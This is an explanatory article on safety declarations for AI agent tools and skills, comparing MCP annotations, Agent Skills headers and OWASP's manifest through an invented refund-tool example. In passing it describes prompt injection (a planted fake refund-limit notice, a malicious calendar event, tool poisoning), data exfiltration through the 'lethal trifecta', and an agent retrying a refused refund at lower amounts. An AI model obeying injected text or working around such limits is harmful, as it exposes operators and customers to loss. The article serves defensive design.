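# Machine-readable safety declarations for AI agent tools and plugins: what they should contain and whether runtimes can enforce them

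## What a safety declaration is and who acts on it

An AI agent is a language model combined with software that lets it take actions such as reading files, searching a mailbox, changing a database or sending money. The model only produces text, so every action goes through a *tool*, a function that the software runs when the model outputs a call to it. Developers publish tools for others to install, much as they publish browser extensions, and the people who install them often haven't read the code.

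A *safety declaration* is a set of structured, machine-readable statements that a tool's author attaches to the tool to describe its risks, limits and safeguards. The author might state that the tool only reads data, that it needs to reach one web address, or that it must never return a password. Whether the declaration has any effect depends on which software reads it and where that software sits in the path of a tool call.

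### One call, from request to effect

In an invented example, an online shop runs a support agent in its website's chat window. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken and asks for her 40 dollars back. The agent has a tool called `issue_refund`.

The shop's developers found that tool, which someone else wrote, in a *store*, a registry or marketplace of tools. They connected it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. MCP has become the common way for agents to find and call outside tools, and developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement. Under MCP, a *server* is a program that offers one or more tools, either on the same machine as the agent or on a distant one. The *host* is the application in which the user works, here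 the shop's chat software. It creates a separate connector, called a client, for each server. The architecture page of the Model Context Protocol (2026) specification also makes the host responsible for security policies and consent. A *runtime* is, more broadly, any software that runs an agent and carries out or refuses its calls. In an MCP system, the host performs most of these functions.

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page describes the steps of a tool call. The client asks the server for its list of tools. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description, a schema that defines the arguments and any *annotations*, which are optional fields where the tool's author describes its behaviour. The host gives the model the names, descriptions and schemas along with the customer's message. The model picks `issue_refund` and fills in an order number and an amount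 of 40. No money has moved yet, because the call is still only structured text, which the host can forward, refuse or show to an employee first. If the host forwards it, the server's code runs and sends the refund instruction to the payment provider. The host then adds the result to the model's context, and the model either requests another tool call or answers the customer.

The messages do not show everything the server's code can access. Many servers run as sub-processes of the agent and inherit its operating-system privileges (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026, *AgentBound*). A refund server that the shop started this way could also read the shop's files, even though none of the messages mention files.

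A *skill*, by contrast, is a folder of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn how to do a task; the shop might have one for handling complaints. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only a file called `SKILL.md`, with a name and description at the top and instructions below. The agent keeps the name and description of every installed skill in its context, and loads the instructions when a task seems to call for them. Those instructions then lead to ordinary tool calls, which a runtime can check. Scripts are harder to check because everything a script does happens inside a single call to run a command. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* that when a skill has the agent run a bundled script, the model receives only the script's output, never its source code.

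### Description, declaration, policy and mechanism

The sentence "refunds stop at 200 dollars" could appear in four places in the shop's system, with very different results.

The refund limit could be written in the tool's description, which the model reads. The model may well respect it, but nothing else in the system checks. The limit could also be in a declaration, as a field with a fixed name and a number, which software can read without interpreting prose. The host could then compare a requested 500 with the declared 200, provided its developers wrote code to do so. The limit could also be part of the policy of the *operator*, the organisation that runs the agent. The shop may want its own, stricter rule, with a supervisor's approval required from 100 dollars upwards, and it would expect that rule to override anything the tool's author wrote. Finally, a mechanism could enforce the limit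 through a check in the host before it forwards the call, a check in the server before it pays, or a limit on the payment account. Only the mechanism stops a refund, and it may not use the description, the declaration or the policy at all.

It is easy to write a declaration that no software acts on. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a skill's author may put any data in a field called `metadata`, but according to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, the program does not act on it. The program also ignores field names it does not recognise, without reporting an error, so a restriction whose field name is misspelled has no effect.

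The difference between a description and a mechanism matters most under attack. *Prompt injection* is text planted in content an agent reads that the model follows as if it were an instruction. For example, a customer's message to the shop could include a fake internal notice saying that the refund limit is now 5,000 dollars. According to a Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog post about annotations, language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker has embedded in a web page or an email. In a demonstration described in the post, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, an MCP calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. The attack can also start in the tool's own description, a variant that Bühler and colleagues list as *tool poisoning*.

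Li and colleagues compare the problem with databases. A well-written database query sends the command and the values separately, so a value can never become a command. A skill has no such separation, because its instructions and the data it works on are both plain text, and the model processes them alike. Later text can therefore cause a model to ignore a limit stated in a description, but it cannot affect a comparison in the host's code, which uses only the number.

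### Hint, ceiling and grant

Software that reads a declaration can treat it as a *hint* that informs a decision, a *ceiling* on what the tool may do, or a *grant* of permission in advance.

Tool annotations in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are hints. A server's author can mark a tool as read-only, and the host may then run it without asking the user for permission. The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a dishonest author can mark a file-deleting tool as read-only. During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered how a client would use a flag it could not trust. According to a post on the MCP blog, hints can inform a policy that also uses other signals, but anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot send data out should get it from network controls or a sandbox,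 a confined environment where code can reach only what it has been given access to.

AgentBound uses the declaration to limit what a server can do. A manifest, the file in which a package states its permissions and other metadata, lists the files, network access and secrets that the server needs. A separate engine runs the server and blocks access to anything else. If the manifest for `issue_refund` named only the payment provider's address, the server could not contact any other address, even if its code tried to. Bühler and colleagues state that this does not prevent misuse within those limits, so a server that may issue refunds can still issue the wrong ones. An earlier system, the plugins that OpenAI offered for ChatGPT in 2023 and 2024, also confined each plugin to the operations in its manifest. According to Li and colleagues, it is still the only widely deployed extension mechanism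 to have done so.

Outsiders misread the grant role most often. A skill's author can fill in an `allowed-tools` field, which Agent Skills defines as a list of "pre-approved" tools. In Claude Code, those tools run without a permission prompt during the turn that invokes the skill. Every other tool stays callable under the user's ordinary permission settings. Anthropic warns in its documentation that "a skill can grant itself broad tool access".

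The same product also has a field that looks almost identical but limits which tools can be used. This field, `tools`, is part of the definition of a *subagent*, a helper agent that the main one can hand a task to. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives the example of a code reviewer that cannot edit files because its list holds only tools for reading and searching them. If `Bash`, the tool that runs shell commands, is added to both lists, the subagent can use the shell and the other tools on its list, but the permission rules still decide whether a person has to approve. The skill can use the shell without approval and keeps access to all its other tools. If `Bash` is then removed, the subagent loses the shell, while the skill keeps it but the user is asked for approval again. In a skill, `allowed-tools: Read` therefore means that nobody will be asked to approve reading, not that the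 skill can only read files.

Li and colleagues offer notation that makes the difference between a ceiling, a grant and a hint exact. Let *A* be the set of all actions available to the agent, and *D* the subset that a skill declares. A user who installs the skill approves *D*, but the skill's instructions can direct the agent to anything in *A*. An enforced ceiling reduces *A* to *D*. A grant leaves *A* unchanged but lets the agent take actions in *D* without asking for approval. A hint changes neither set and affects only how cautiously the host treats a call. A skill's author also can't rely on every host to interpret a declaration the same way. Claude Code applies `allowed-tools`, but Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building other agents, does not read the field.

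An author's incentive to declare inaccurately also depends on the declaration's role. *Under-declaration* means that a tool can do something its author did not state, and *over-declaration* means that the author stated something the tool does not do. Under an enforced ceiling, an author who leaves out a needed permission breaks the tool and soon finds out, so authors are tempted to over-declare. With a hint, leaving out a risk breaks nothing and spares the user some interruptions, so they are tempted to under-declare. With a grant, authors are again tempted to over-declare, because each extra entry means the user is asked one fewer question. An operator needs to trust the author least when a ceiling is enforced, but someone still has to judge whether the ceiling is too high.

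### Three principles from 1975

Much of this is familiar in computer security. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for controlling what programs may access, and three of them apply directly to declarations.

*Least privilege* means that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires, which limits the damage from an accident or error. An operator can apply it only if they know what the job requires, and a declaration is an easy way to find out. Li and colleagues point out that a runtime may confine a skill in a sandbox, but nobody can tell whether the sandbox is adequate because the skill's author never had to state what the skill needs.

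*Complete mediation* means checking every access to every object for authority. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the authority may have changed since then. When a user approves a skill at installation, that approval is reused in every later session, even after the author has rewritten the skill's contents.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that a system denies access unless there is a reason to allow it. This is safer because an error in a list of permissions blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and perhaps nobody notices. A system *fails closed* if it refuses when a check cannot be made, and *fails open* if it proceeds.

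In Claude Code, losing a declaration can either tighten or loosen the limits on an agent, depending on the field. If a typing error makes the header of a skill file unreadable, the skill still loads, with none of its fields set. Losing an `allowed-tools` grant means the user sees a few more prompts, but losing a `disallowed-tools` list, which removes tools while the skill is active, makes the forbidden tools available again. Similarly, a subagent without a `tools` list inherits every tool available to subagents, according to Anthropic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has more cautious defaults. A tool without annotations counts as possibly destructive and in contact with the outside world, though clients vary in how strictly they honour this, according to the protocol's blog.

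### The refund tool's safety block

Suppose the developer of `issue_refund` attached the following declaration. MCP tool definitions and skill files both have a `name` and a `description`, but neither format defines the `safety` field or anything under it. Those fields, like the shop, are invented for this example.

```yaml
name: issue_refund
description: Refund an order to the card that paid for it.
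safety:
  risk_level: medium
  prohibited_outputs:
    - full_card_number
  mitigations:
    - max_refund_usd: 200
  fallback: hand_over_to_person
```

The model cannot act on any line under `safety` unless the host copies the block into its context, and there it becomes more description. The parties that could do something with it are these:

| Line | Store | Host | Server |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
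| Medium risk | Could send the tool to a reviewer before listing it | Could ask an employee before each call | Nothing: "medium" names no action to block |
| No full card numbers | Could run the tool on sample orders and inspect the results | Could search each result before the model or the customer sees it | Could mask all but the last four digits |
| 200-dollar cap | Could look for the limit in the server's code | Could compare the amount with 200 before forwarding the call | Could refuse before paying |
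| Handover to a person | Could test what happens after a refusal | Could stop the agent and pass the conversation to an employee | Could return an error that gives the reason |

The cap can be read in all three ways, even though it is a number that can be compared with the amount in the call. It is a hint if the server already enforces the limit and the author is only informing others. It is a ceiling if the author expects the host to refuse anything larger. A hurried developer could also take it as a grant and let every refund up to 200 dollars through without asking anyone. The word "mitigations" does not show which reading is meant. The author also gave no period for the cap, so refunds of 200, 200 and 100 dollars on one order would each pass and add up to 500.

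That sequence is plausible because of how MCP handles refusals. When a server rejects the values in a call, it returns an error, and the Model Context Protocol specification recommends that the client show the error to the model so that it can retry with adjusted arguments. This is sensible for a wrongly formatted date, but after a refund of 500 dollars is refused, a cooperative model might try 200. The fallback line prevents this only if the host ends the loop and brings in an employee. MCP also lets a server ask the user a question through the host, a feature called *elicitation*, but the user here is the customer, who should not be approving her own refund.

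## What current formats let authors declare

Authors can currently describe a tool's risks in three main places: the annotations of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the header of a skill file, and a manifest format from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Converting a declaration between formats can be difficult because a list of tools can be a restriction in one format and a permission in another.

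### The four hints in MCP

MCP added tool annotations in its revision of 26 March 2025. A month earlier, *Add sensitive flag for the Tool* (bilby91, 2025) had proposed a single flag for operations that need extra security. bilby91 first considered a flag that would call for confirmation, but chose one that described the operation. MCP's annotations take the same approach, in which the author describes the tool and the client decides how to react.

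The annotations consist of a display title and four yes-or-no fields. The definitions and defaults below come from *mcp_types*, the type reference for the Model Context Protocol's official Python SDK, and the examples of client behaviour come from the protocol's blog.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | What a client could do if it is true |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation |
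| `destructiveHint` | The tool may make destructive changes (if false, it only adds things) | True | Show a warning first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | False | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool may deal with an open-ended set of outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

`destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` apply only to tools that are not read-only. An author could truthfully set `destructiveHint` to false for a tool that sends emails, publishes photos or pays out money, because these actions add something and delete nothing, even though their effects are hard or impossible to undo.

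The meaning of `openWorldHint` depends on where the server runs. The type reference gives web search as an example of an open world and a memory tool as a closed one, but according to the blog, "external" might mean anything outside the company's network or anything beyond the user's machine. The hint also combines the risk of reading text that a stranger may have written with the risk of sending data to a stranger.

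A client should assume the more cautious value when a hint is missing, but its developers have to program this themselves. In the Python kit, a missing hint arrives as `None`, which Python treats as false in a condition. A client that checks `if destructive_hint:` before showing a warning would therefore show no warning for an unannotated tool, even though the documented default is true. The same kind of check would also treat the tool as closed-world. This would happen often, since many servers ship without annotations.

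### Whether an untrusted hint has any use

During the original review, Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag it couldn't trust. Basil Hosmer went further, arguing that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the result was a compromise in which annotations were included as hints that clients must distrust by default, and each client decides how far to rely on a particular server's annotations. The type reference is closer to Hosmer's position, stating that clients "should never make tool use decisions" based on annotations from untrusted servers.

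The defaults strengthen Hosmer's case. Any value that differs from a default leads a client to take fewer precautions. The client skips a confirmation, drops a warning, retries a call or examines the output less closely. A dishonest author would choose these values, while the default values only repeat what the client should already assume. A client that applies the defaults therefore gains nothing from an untrusted server's hints. A warning from such a server could help only a client that treats unannotated tools as harmless.

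Hints are more useful when a trustworthy server returns malicious content, as is common in prompt injection. For example, a reputable company's mail server returns whatever strangers have sent to the user. If the company marks its mail-reading tool as open-world, the host can treat each message as a possible attack, and an attacker who writes a message cannot change the mark.

The client still has to decide which servers to trust, and it can't rely on the name a server reports. The type reference describes this name as "self-reported and unverified" and suitable only for display, logging and debugging. The Model Context Protocol specification adds that two servers may have the same name. The client needs another basis for trust, such as a list of server addresses that the operator has approved. According to the blog, most clients simply trust any server the user has installed.

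### Five questions for new annotations

By March 2026, contributors had filed five proposals for new annotations or closely related features. Several respond to what the software developer Simon Willison calls the *lethal trifecta*, in which an agent has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. An attacker who controls some of the content can trick the model into reading the private data and sending it out. The shop's support agent would have all three capabilities if it could look up orders, read customers' messages and send emails. Even if each tool's annotations were accurate, none would reveal the danger, which comes from having the tools together in one session.

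The blog lists five tentative questions for judging new annotations, starting with what a client would do differently because of the annotation. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, had already complained that an early draft of the governance proposal left this unclear. The refund tool's `risk_level: medium` has the same problem unless hosts agree on how to handle a medium risk.

Anyone proposing a field should also ask whether it is useful without trust. According to the blog, a title is useful even from an untrusted source, since the worst outcome is a bad display name, whereas a claim to be read-only is useful only if the client believes it. Another question is whether the field helps a client reason about combinations of tools. The existing `openWorldHint` helps a little, because a client could use it to notice that a session combines tools for private data with tools that contact outsiders.

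The blog post also distinguishes between fields that are hints and fields that are contracts. If a field is useful only if it is accurate, the post recommends enforcing it in the authorisation system, the network connection or the runtime. The refund tool's 200-dollar cap belongs in one of those places if the shop intends it as a guarantee.

The `_meta` part of a tool definition already lets anyone add fields under a name of their own, but it is unclear whether that would be enough. The blog sensibly suggests trying an idea there before proposing it for the whole protocol. However, off-the-shelf clients won't read keys they don't recognise, so the trials will mostly take place in organisations that run both the server and the client. Because those organisations already trust their own servers, the trials will provide little evidence of how a field works when the server and client are run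 by parties that don't know each other.

The community also disagrees about how many annotations it needs. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction and rely on sandboxes, while large organisations want many more fields.

### Proposals for trust, sensitivity and governance

Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums) and Robert Reichel of OpenAI wrote the trust and sensitivity proposal, Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP) 1913. They would annotate the data that passes through tools as well as the tools themselves. *SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) describes how a server could mark a result as sensitive, private, open-world or connected with malicious activity, and could add an attribution. Servers could also mark individual items, so a page of search results could contain both private and public entries. Later requests would carry the marks. If the shop's order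 lookup returned a customer's address marked as private, the host could refuse to send an email outside the company.

Marking a result as "sensitive" addresses a weakness of the four existing hints, which describe a tool in general and not what it returned in a particular call. It also changes the author's incentives, because a false mark only makes the session stricter. A client can therefore safely accept a mark from a server it does not trust. However, a dishonest or careless author can still leave out a mark that is needed.

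In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, Kapil Sharma of Microsoft (posting as kapil8811) submitted a trial Python kit for the proposal. Its more specific fields let a server's author state whether a tool handles health, personal or financial data or credentials, where its inputs and outputs go, and how severe the outcome of a call could be. The kit includes a policy engine that acts on these fields and an example server for a clinic with eight annotated tools. Sharma tested the code on examples from the kit itself, so the tests did not measure how accurately other authors would fill in the fields.

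*SEP-1862* deals with tools that can perform several operations. A `manage_files` tool that can read and delete has to carry `destructiveHint: true`, so users see a warning even when the agent is only reading. Under the proposal, a client could send the server the tool's name and intended arguments before making the call. The server would reply with a tool definition whose annotations fit that operation, such as `readOnlyHint: true` for a read. The ordinary annotations would still describe the worst case, and a client that wasn't going to ask the user anyway could skip the extra request.

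During the review, the contributor connor4312 asked what a client should do if the reply contained a different argument schema from the original, since the arguments might no longer be valid. The extra step would also weaken privacy, because the server would receive the arguments before the user had seen them. The specification recommends showing a tool's inputs to the user before calling the server, to prevent data from leaking.

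Judging by its title, *Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX*, the governance proposal SEP-1984 has the broadest scope. It also prompted Hefner's objection. Three narrower proposals, for `unsafeOutputHint`, `secretHint` and `trustedHint`, were at an earlier stage in March 2026 and had no sponsor.

None of these additions is in the Model Context Protocol specification of 28 July 2026. Its changelog has no entry for tool annotations, and the official type reference for that revision still has only the title and the four hints. The *Tool Annotations Charter*, the founding document of a group that discusses such proposals, lists SEP-1862, SEP-1913 and SEP-1984 as drafts. The group can make recommendations but can't change the specification.

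The July revision changed how long a client may rely on an annotation. A server now states how long clients may keep its list of tools, and the Model Context Protocol specification's example uses five minutes. If the author changes a read-only tool into one that deletes files, a client could keep relying on the old read-only annotation until that period ends. Servers can announce changes, but only to clients that have subscribed.

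New annotations could next be added in the release due on 30 March 2027, which Model Context Protocol's *Posts* announced in November 2026. Under the schedule announced with it, proposals must be final and merged two and a half months before the release, so the drafts have until about the middle of January. Any that miss the deadline would have to wait for a later release, and the next is due on 28 September 2027.

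### What a skill's header contains

The Agent Skills specification defines six header fields. Authors must provide a `name` and `description`, and can add a licence, a `compatibility` note, a `metadata` map and `allowed-tools`.

The `compatibility` field comes closest to stating what the skill needs. One of the specification's examples mentions `git`, `docker`, `jq` and internet access. This helps a person decide whether to install the skill, but the field is free text of up to 500 characters, so a runtime would have to interpret prose to find out that the skill needs the network. The `metadata` field is easier for software to read, but it maps text keys to text values. To include the refund tool's nested safety block, an author would have to flatten it or pack it into a single string.

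The `allowed-tools` field pre-approves tools but does not restrict a skill to them. In the specification's example, `Bash(git:*) Bash(jq:*) Read`, the first entry pre-approves shell commands that start with `git` and leaves the rules for other commands unchanged. The specification describes the entries as tools the skill "may use", which a reader could easily take to mean that it may use no others. An author who omits the field pre-approves no tools but does not forbid any either. The format has no standard field for forbidding a tool.

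Even an approval limited to `git` commands can be broad, because the `*` includes commands that upload files to another computer or discard unsaved work. The specification labels the field experimental and says that support varies between agents. The project's validator checks that the header is valid and follows the naming rules, but it would accept a correctly formatted header with a false description.

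### OWASP's Universal Skill Format

OWASP's *Universal Skill Format v1.0*, last updated in April 2026, has many more security fields. It is meant to preserve a skill's security properties when people reuse the skill on another platform.

Under `permissions`, the author lists the files a skill may read or write, the network addresses it may contact and the tools it may use, and states whether it may use the shell. OWASP's example allows one network address and denies all others. A `deny_write` list protects files such as `SOUL.md` and `MEMORY.md`, which OWASP describes as critical to the agent's identity. A skill that could edit an agent's stored memories might keep influencing the agent after the user removed the skill.

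These entries look like upper limits on what a skill may do, but a runtime would need rules for resolving conflicts between them. OWASP's example lets the skill write to a configuration file, yet its tool list contains only tools for fetching web pages and reading files. It also requires `curl`, a command-line program for making web requests, while setting `shell` to false. The specification does not explain how these entries combine, so two runtimes could restrict the same skill differently.

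The `risk_tier` field is meant to let operators automate approvals, for instance by sending some tiers to a reviewer. The example skill has the tier L1, but the specification doesn't define the tiers, so an operator can't assume that two authors mean the same thing by L1.

`scan_status` records which scanner checked the skill, when it did so and the result. This information is useful if the reader can confirm it with the scanner's operator. Otherwise the reader has only the manifest author's word, and a malicious author can falsely write "pass". The field also has no fingerprint of the scanned files, so a reader can't use it to tell whether the author changed them after the scan.

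The last two fields can provide stronger evidence. `content_hash` is a short fingerprint computed from the skill's contents, so it changes if anyone alters them. `signature` is a value that only the holder of a secret key can produce and anyone with the matching public key can check. Together they can show that the skill is the one the key holder published, but not that its permissions are sensible or its description true.

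The manifest contains the author's public key, so an attacker who replaces the whole package can also replace the key, the hash and the signature. A reader has to get the key independently, perhaps through the web domain the manifest gives as the author's identity. The specification also doesn't state which files the hash covers. A hash can't cover the line that contains it, so software needs a rule for what to leave out. If the rule excluded the whole manifest, someone could widen the permissions without changing the hash, and only a signature that covered the manifest would reveal the change.

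OWASP calls six fields required, including `permissions`, `risk_tier` and `content_hash`, but says only that a compliant manifest "SHOULD" have them. It also says that skills in production "SHOULD" have a signature. In technical standards, this word normally means a recommendation that allows exceptions, so a store that wanted to rely on these fields would have to make them compulsory itself.

Moving a manifest to another platform could also reverse its meaning. Suppose a conversion program copied OWASP's `permissions.tools` list into the `allowed-tools` field of an Agent Skills header. The original list limits the skill to two tools, but the copy would pre-approve those tools and leave all the others available. A program that ignores unfamiliar fields, as Claude Code does, could load an OWASP manifest without enforcing its permissions.

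### The formats compared

Individuals have also proposed agent manifests as Internet-Drafts, the working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and it expires after six months unless the author updates or replaces it. These manifests are not standards, and a developer can't expect an ordinary host to read them.

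The table compares the two skill formats with MCP's current annotations and the draft additions in SEP-1913, including the fields of Sharma's trial kit.

| Field | MCP annotations | SEP-1913 and trial kit (draft) | Agent Skills | OWASP format |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk level | No overall level, only four hints | Severity of the outcome | None | `risk_tier`, with undefined tiers |
| Permissions | None | Destinations of inputs and outputs, as a description | Advance approvals in `allowed-tools`; needs as free text | Files, network, shell and tools |
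| Prohibited outputs | None | Marks for sensitive results, but no prohibition | None | None |
| Mitigations | None | None | None | None, though `scan_status` reports an earlier check |
| Fallback | None, though `idempotentHint` covers retries | None | None | None |
| Proof of origin | None | Attribution, without proof | None | Author's identity and key, `signature`, `content_hash` |

### The refund tool in MCP

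The developer of `issue_refund` could write this definition for MCP:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Refund an order to the card that paid for it.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_number": { "type": "string" },
      "amount_usd": { "type": "number", "maximum": 200 }
    },
    "required": ["order_number", "amount_usd"]
  },
  "annotations": {
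    "title": "Issue refund",
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": false,
    "openWorldHint": true
  }
}
```

A refund adds a transaction, so the tool is not read-only. It is debatable whether only adding a transaction counts as destructive, but a careful developer would keep the warning. Two identical calls would pay the customer twice unless the server detects duplicates, so the tool is not idempotent. It also contacts an outside payment provider.

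All four values match the defaults, so deleting them would not change how a host that applies the defaults treats the tool. A tool that erased the shop's entire order database would give the host the same four values.

Tool authors can declare the 200-dollar refund cap in the argument schema but not in the annotations. The Model Context Protocol specification requires servers to validate their inputs, so a compliant server would refuse a request for 500 dollars. But the schema applies to each call separately, so a series of smaller refunds totaling more than 200 dollars would still be accepted.

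The developer could partly replace the ban on full card numbers with an *output schema*, which defines the structure of a tool's results. The schema could allow only one field, for the last four digits of the card number. The server would have to follow the schema and the client should check results against it, but a result can also contain ordinary text, which the schema does not cover.

The medium risk level and the handover to a person have no equivalent. The developer could put the original safety block in `_meta`, under a key such as `com.example/safety`, and the shop could program its own host to act on it. The block would have no effect in an off-the-shelf host, so a refused refund would not reach an employee.

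## Stating risk levels and permissions

A host can act on a risk level, such as the refund tool's "medium", only if the level comes from a fixed list, has known criteria for which tools belong in it, and is tied to a particular action. The shop could program its host to run low-risk tools without asking, show medium-risk calls to an employee, and refuse high-risk calls. Without the criteria, as with OWASP's undefined tiers, an operator can assign an action to a level but can't tell which tools will be given that level.

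A fixed list of levels also works better than a numerical score. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) argues for fixed levels of trust in a skill because an agent could argue its way to more permission in small steps under a continuous score, while a move between fixed levels takes one decision that someone can audit and revoke. The same reasoning applies to risk, since the host has to turn any score into a choice between running the call, asking and refusing.

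### Chosen and computed levels

The author can choose the risk level, or state the tool's effects and let the operator's software compute the level from them.

Suppose the refund tool's developer chose "medium" because 200 dollars seemed a modest amount. The developer knows how the tool works but not what kind of shop will use it. A furniture seller might hardly notice a mistaken refund of 200 dollars, while a seller of two-dollar stickers would want to know at once. The developer might also be tempted to choose "low", which would be hard to prove wrong because it isn't a testable claim.

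If the level were computed, the developer would instead state that the tool pays out up to 200 dollars a call through one payment provider. The shop's own rule would turn those facts into a level. Other people can check the facts, and the shop can change its threshold without waiting for every developer to publish a new version.

A computed risk level can still be wrong. A rule that looks only for deletions would rate the refund tool as low-risk, because a refund adds a transaction rather than deleting one. If the developer forgot to mention that the tool also returns the customer's home address, the computed level would look more objective than the developer's guess but rest on incomplete facts. Computing the level moves the error from the developer's judgement to the list of effects, where a reviewer has a better chance of finding it.

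A store could also have a language model work out the effects. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2025) did this for 12,230 MCP tools in *Parasites in the Toolchain*, asking whether each tool could bring in outside content, read private data or send data out. The model found 98.0% of the capabilities that human reviewers identified, and the reviewers agreed with 85.5% of those it reported. They saw the model's answer and reasoning before they decided, which may have increased the agreement. The model also worked from the servers' own descriptions, so a misleading description could produce a misleading label.

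### What a level should reflect

A useful level depends on whether the operator can undo the effect, whether it reaches outside the operator's systems, how sensitive the data is and how much someone could lose. Unlike MCP's hints, these factors separate the refund tool from one that erases the order database:

| Factor | `look_up_order` | `issue_refund` | `erase_orders` |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
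| Reversibility | Changes nothing | The shop can't take the money back by itself | The shop needs a backup |
| Outside reach | None | Payment provider and customer's bank | None |
| Sensitivity of data | One customer's name and address | One customer's payment record | Every customer's records |
| Largest loss | One customer's privacy | 200 dollars per call | The whole order history |

Averaging the factors would understate the eraser's risk, because its lack of outside reach would lower the average even though one call could ruin the shop. Using the worst factor avoids this, but the shop then has to set its thresholds carefully. If any personal data counted as highly sensitive, a simple order lookup would be rated "high", the same as the eraser.

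The size of the loss also depends on how often the agent can call the tool. Fifty refunds of 200 dollars in a day come to 10,000 dollars. The tool's author can supply a limit per call but can't know how many conversations the shop handles, so the operator has to add a limit per day.

The choice of what to rate also matters. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025), a risk framework from Singapore's government technology agency and a university there, rates capabilities rather than tools. Several search tools do much the same thing, while GitHub's single MCP server can both read proposed code changes and commit code. One level for that whole server would make reading look as risky as committing. The framework's entry for business transactions includes the condition that they stay "within authorized limits", so the shop would rate the capability with the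 200-dollar cap included.

### Metere's vocabulary of capabilities

Metere proposes a short list of capabilities from which a skill's author would have to declare every one the skill intends to use:

| Capability | What it permits |
| --- | --- |
| `net.egress(host)` | Contacting one network host |
| `fs.read(path)` | Reading files under a path |
| `fs.write.rev(path)` | Writing in a way the runtime can roll back |
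| `fs.write.irrev(path)` | Deleting, overwriting or truncating files |
| `tool.invoke(name)` | Calling a named tool |
| `spawn.proc(cmd)` | Starting another program |
| `publish(channel, …)` | Posting to an outside channel |
| `pay(token, amount)` | Transferring money or something like it |
| `mutate.schema(target)` | Changing the structure of a database or configuration |

Runtimes can add entries to the capability list, but a runtime will not load a skill that has a capability it doesn't recognise. The `net.egress` and `publish` entries cover a skill's reach outside the system, and the amount in `pay` covers the size of a possible loss. The manifest records sensitivity in a separate field, using a classification label like those in military systems.

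Metere's design depends mainly on whether a write is reversible, because only irreversible calls must go through an approval step. A write is reversible if the runtime can restore the affected object from a recent snapshot without anyone else's help. Sending an email is irreversible, and so is deleting a file from a remote store that the runtime doesn't control.

Inspecting a tool's code doesn't settle which kind of write it makes, because the same code can make either kind depending on the runtime. Suppose a tool overwrites a price list. One runtime sends the write through a *transaction buffer*, which holds the change in memory until the runtime commits or discards it. Another sends the write straight to disk, and the old prices are lost. The tool's author can't know which runtime a user has, and the runtime can't classify the write in advance by examining the file system, since ordinary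 file systems don't expose enough information. But the runtime sets the route for each call, so Metere classifies the write by its route.

An author still has to write either `fs.write.rev` or `fs.write.irrev` in the manifest. `fs.write.rev` is best read as a request for the buffered route, and a runtime without a buffer should treat the write as irreversible whichever label is used.

The operator can change whether a payment call is reversible. A refund is irreversible once the provider has sent the money. If `issue_refund` instead added each refund to a queue that the shop released every evening, the agent's call would be reversible until then, and the declared amount would stay the same. Only the evening release would need the stricter treatment.

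A reversible action can still cause harm. Rolling back a file doesn't help if a customer has already acted on the wrong price or someone has already read a secret.

### Broad and scoped permissions

A *scoped* permission adds a limit to an operation: one host in place of "network", one folder in place of "files", one amount in place of "payments". Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, write such a permission as a pair (*operation*, *scope*) and define when one permission is weaker than another:

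(*op*₁, *σ*₁) ≼ (*op*₂, *σ*₂) exactly when *op*₁ = *op*₂ and *σ*₁ ⊆ *σ*₂

Permission to send data to `api.payments.example` is thus weaker than permission to send data anywhere, and neither is weaker or stronger than permission to write a file. The definition lets software check whether a tool's request fits within an operator's policy. If the shop allows refund tools to contact only that host, its software can accept a tool that requests access to the host and reject one that requests access to the whole network.

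The permission "network" is easy for a tool's author to write, and it remains true however the code changes. To name the hosts instead, the author has to find every address that the code and its libraries contact, and must publish a new manifest when the payment provider changes its address. Naming folders is harder still, because users keep files in different places. A reviewer can read "network" in a second, but it doesn't show whether the tool contacts a payment provider or a thief's server. A list of hosts takes longer to read, but the reviewer can ask why a refund tool would need each one.

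In Zhao and colleagues' study, reviewers took 21 seconds per tool on average to check the model's three broad labels, with about 10 seconds for a simple file reader and close to a minute for a tool that searched several sources. Judging individual hosts and folders would presumably take longer. The extra work may be worth it. When Jiang and colleagues varied the quality of the manifests that their enforcement system relied on, the system blocked every attack in that test with manifests written by experts, but only 27.3% with naive ones. Their manifest checker warns about common errors, including scopes that allow everything.

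A candid declaration can also count against the tool's developer. *ToolGuardian* (2026) tested security policies for agents' tools and found that more detailed evidence about what a tool could do sometimes led the system to restrict or reject powerful but legitimate tools. A developer who expects this has a reason to keep the declaration vague, unless the store treats vague entries at least as strictly.

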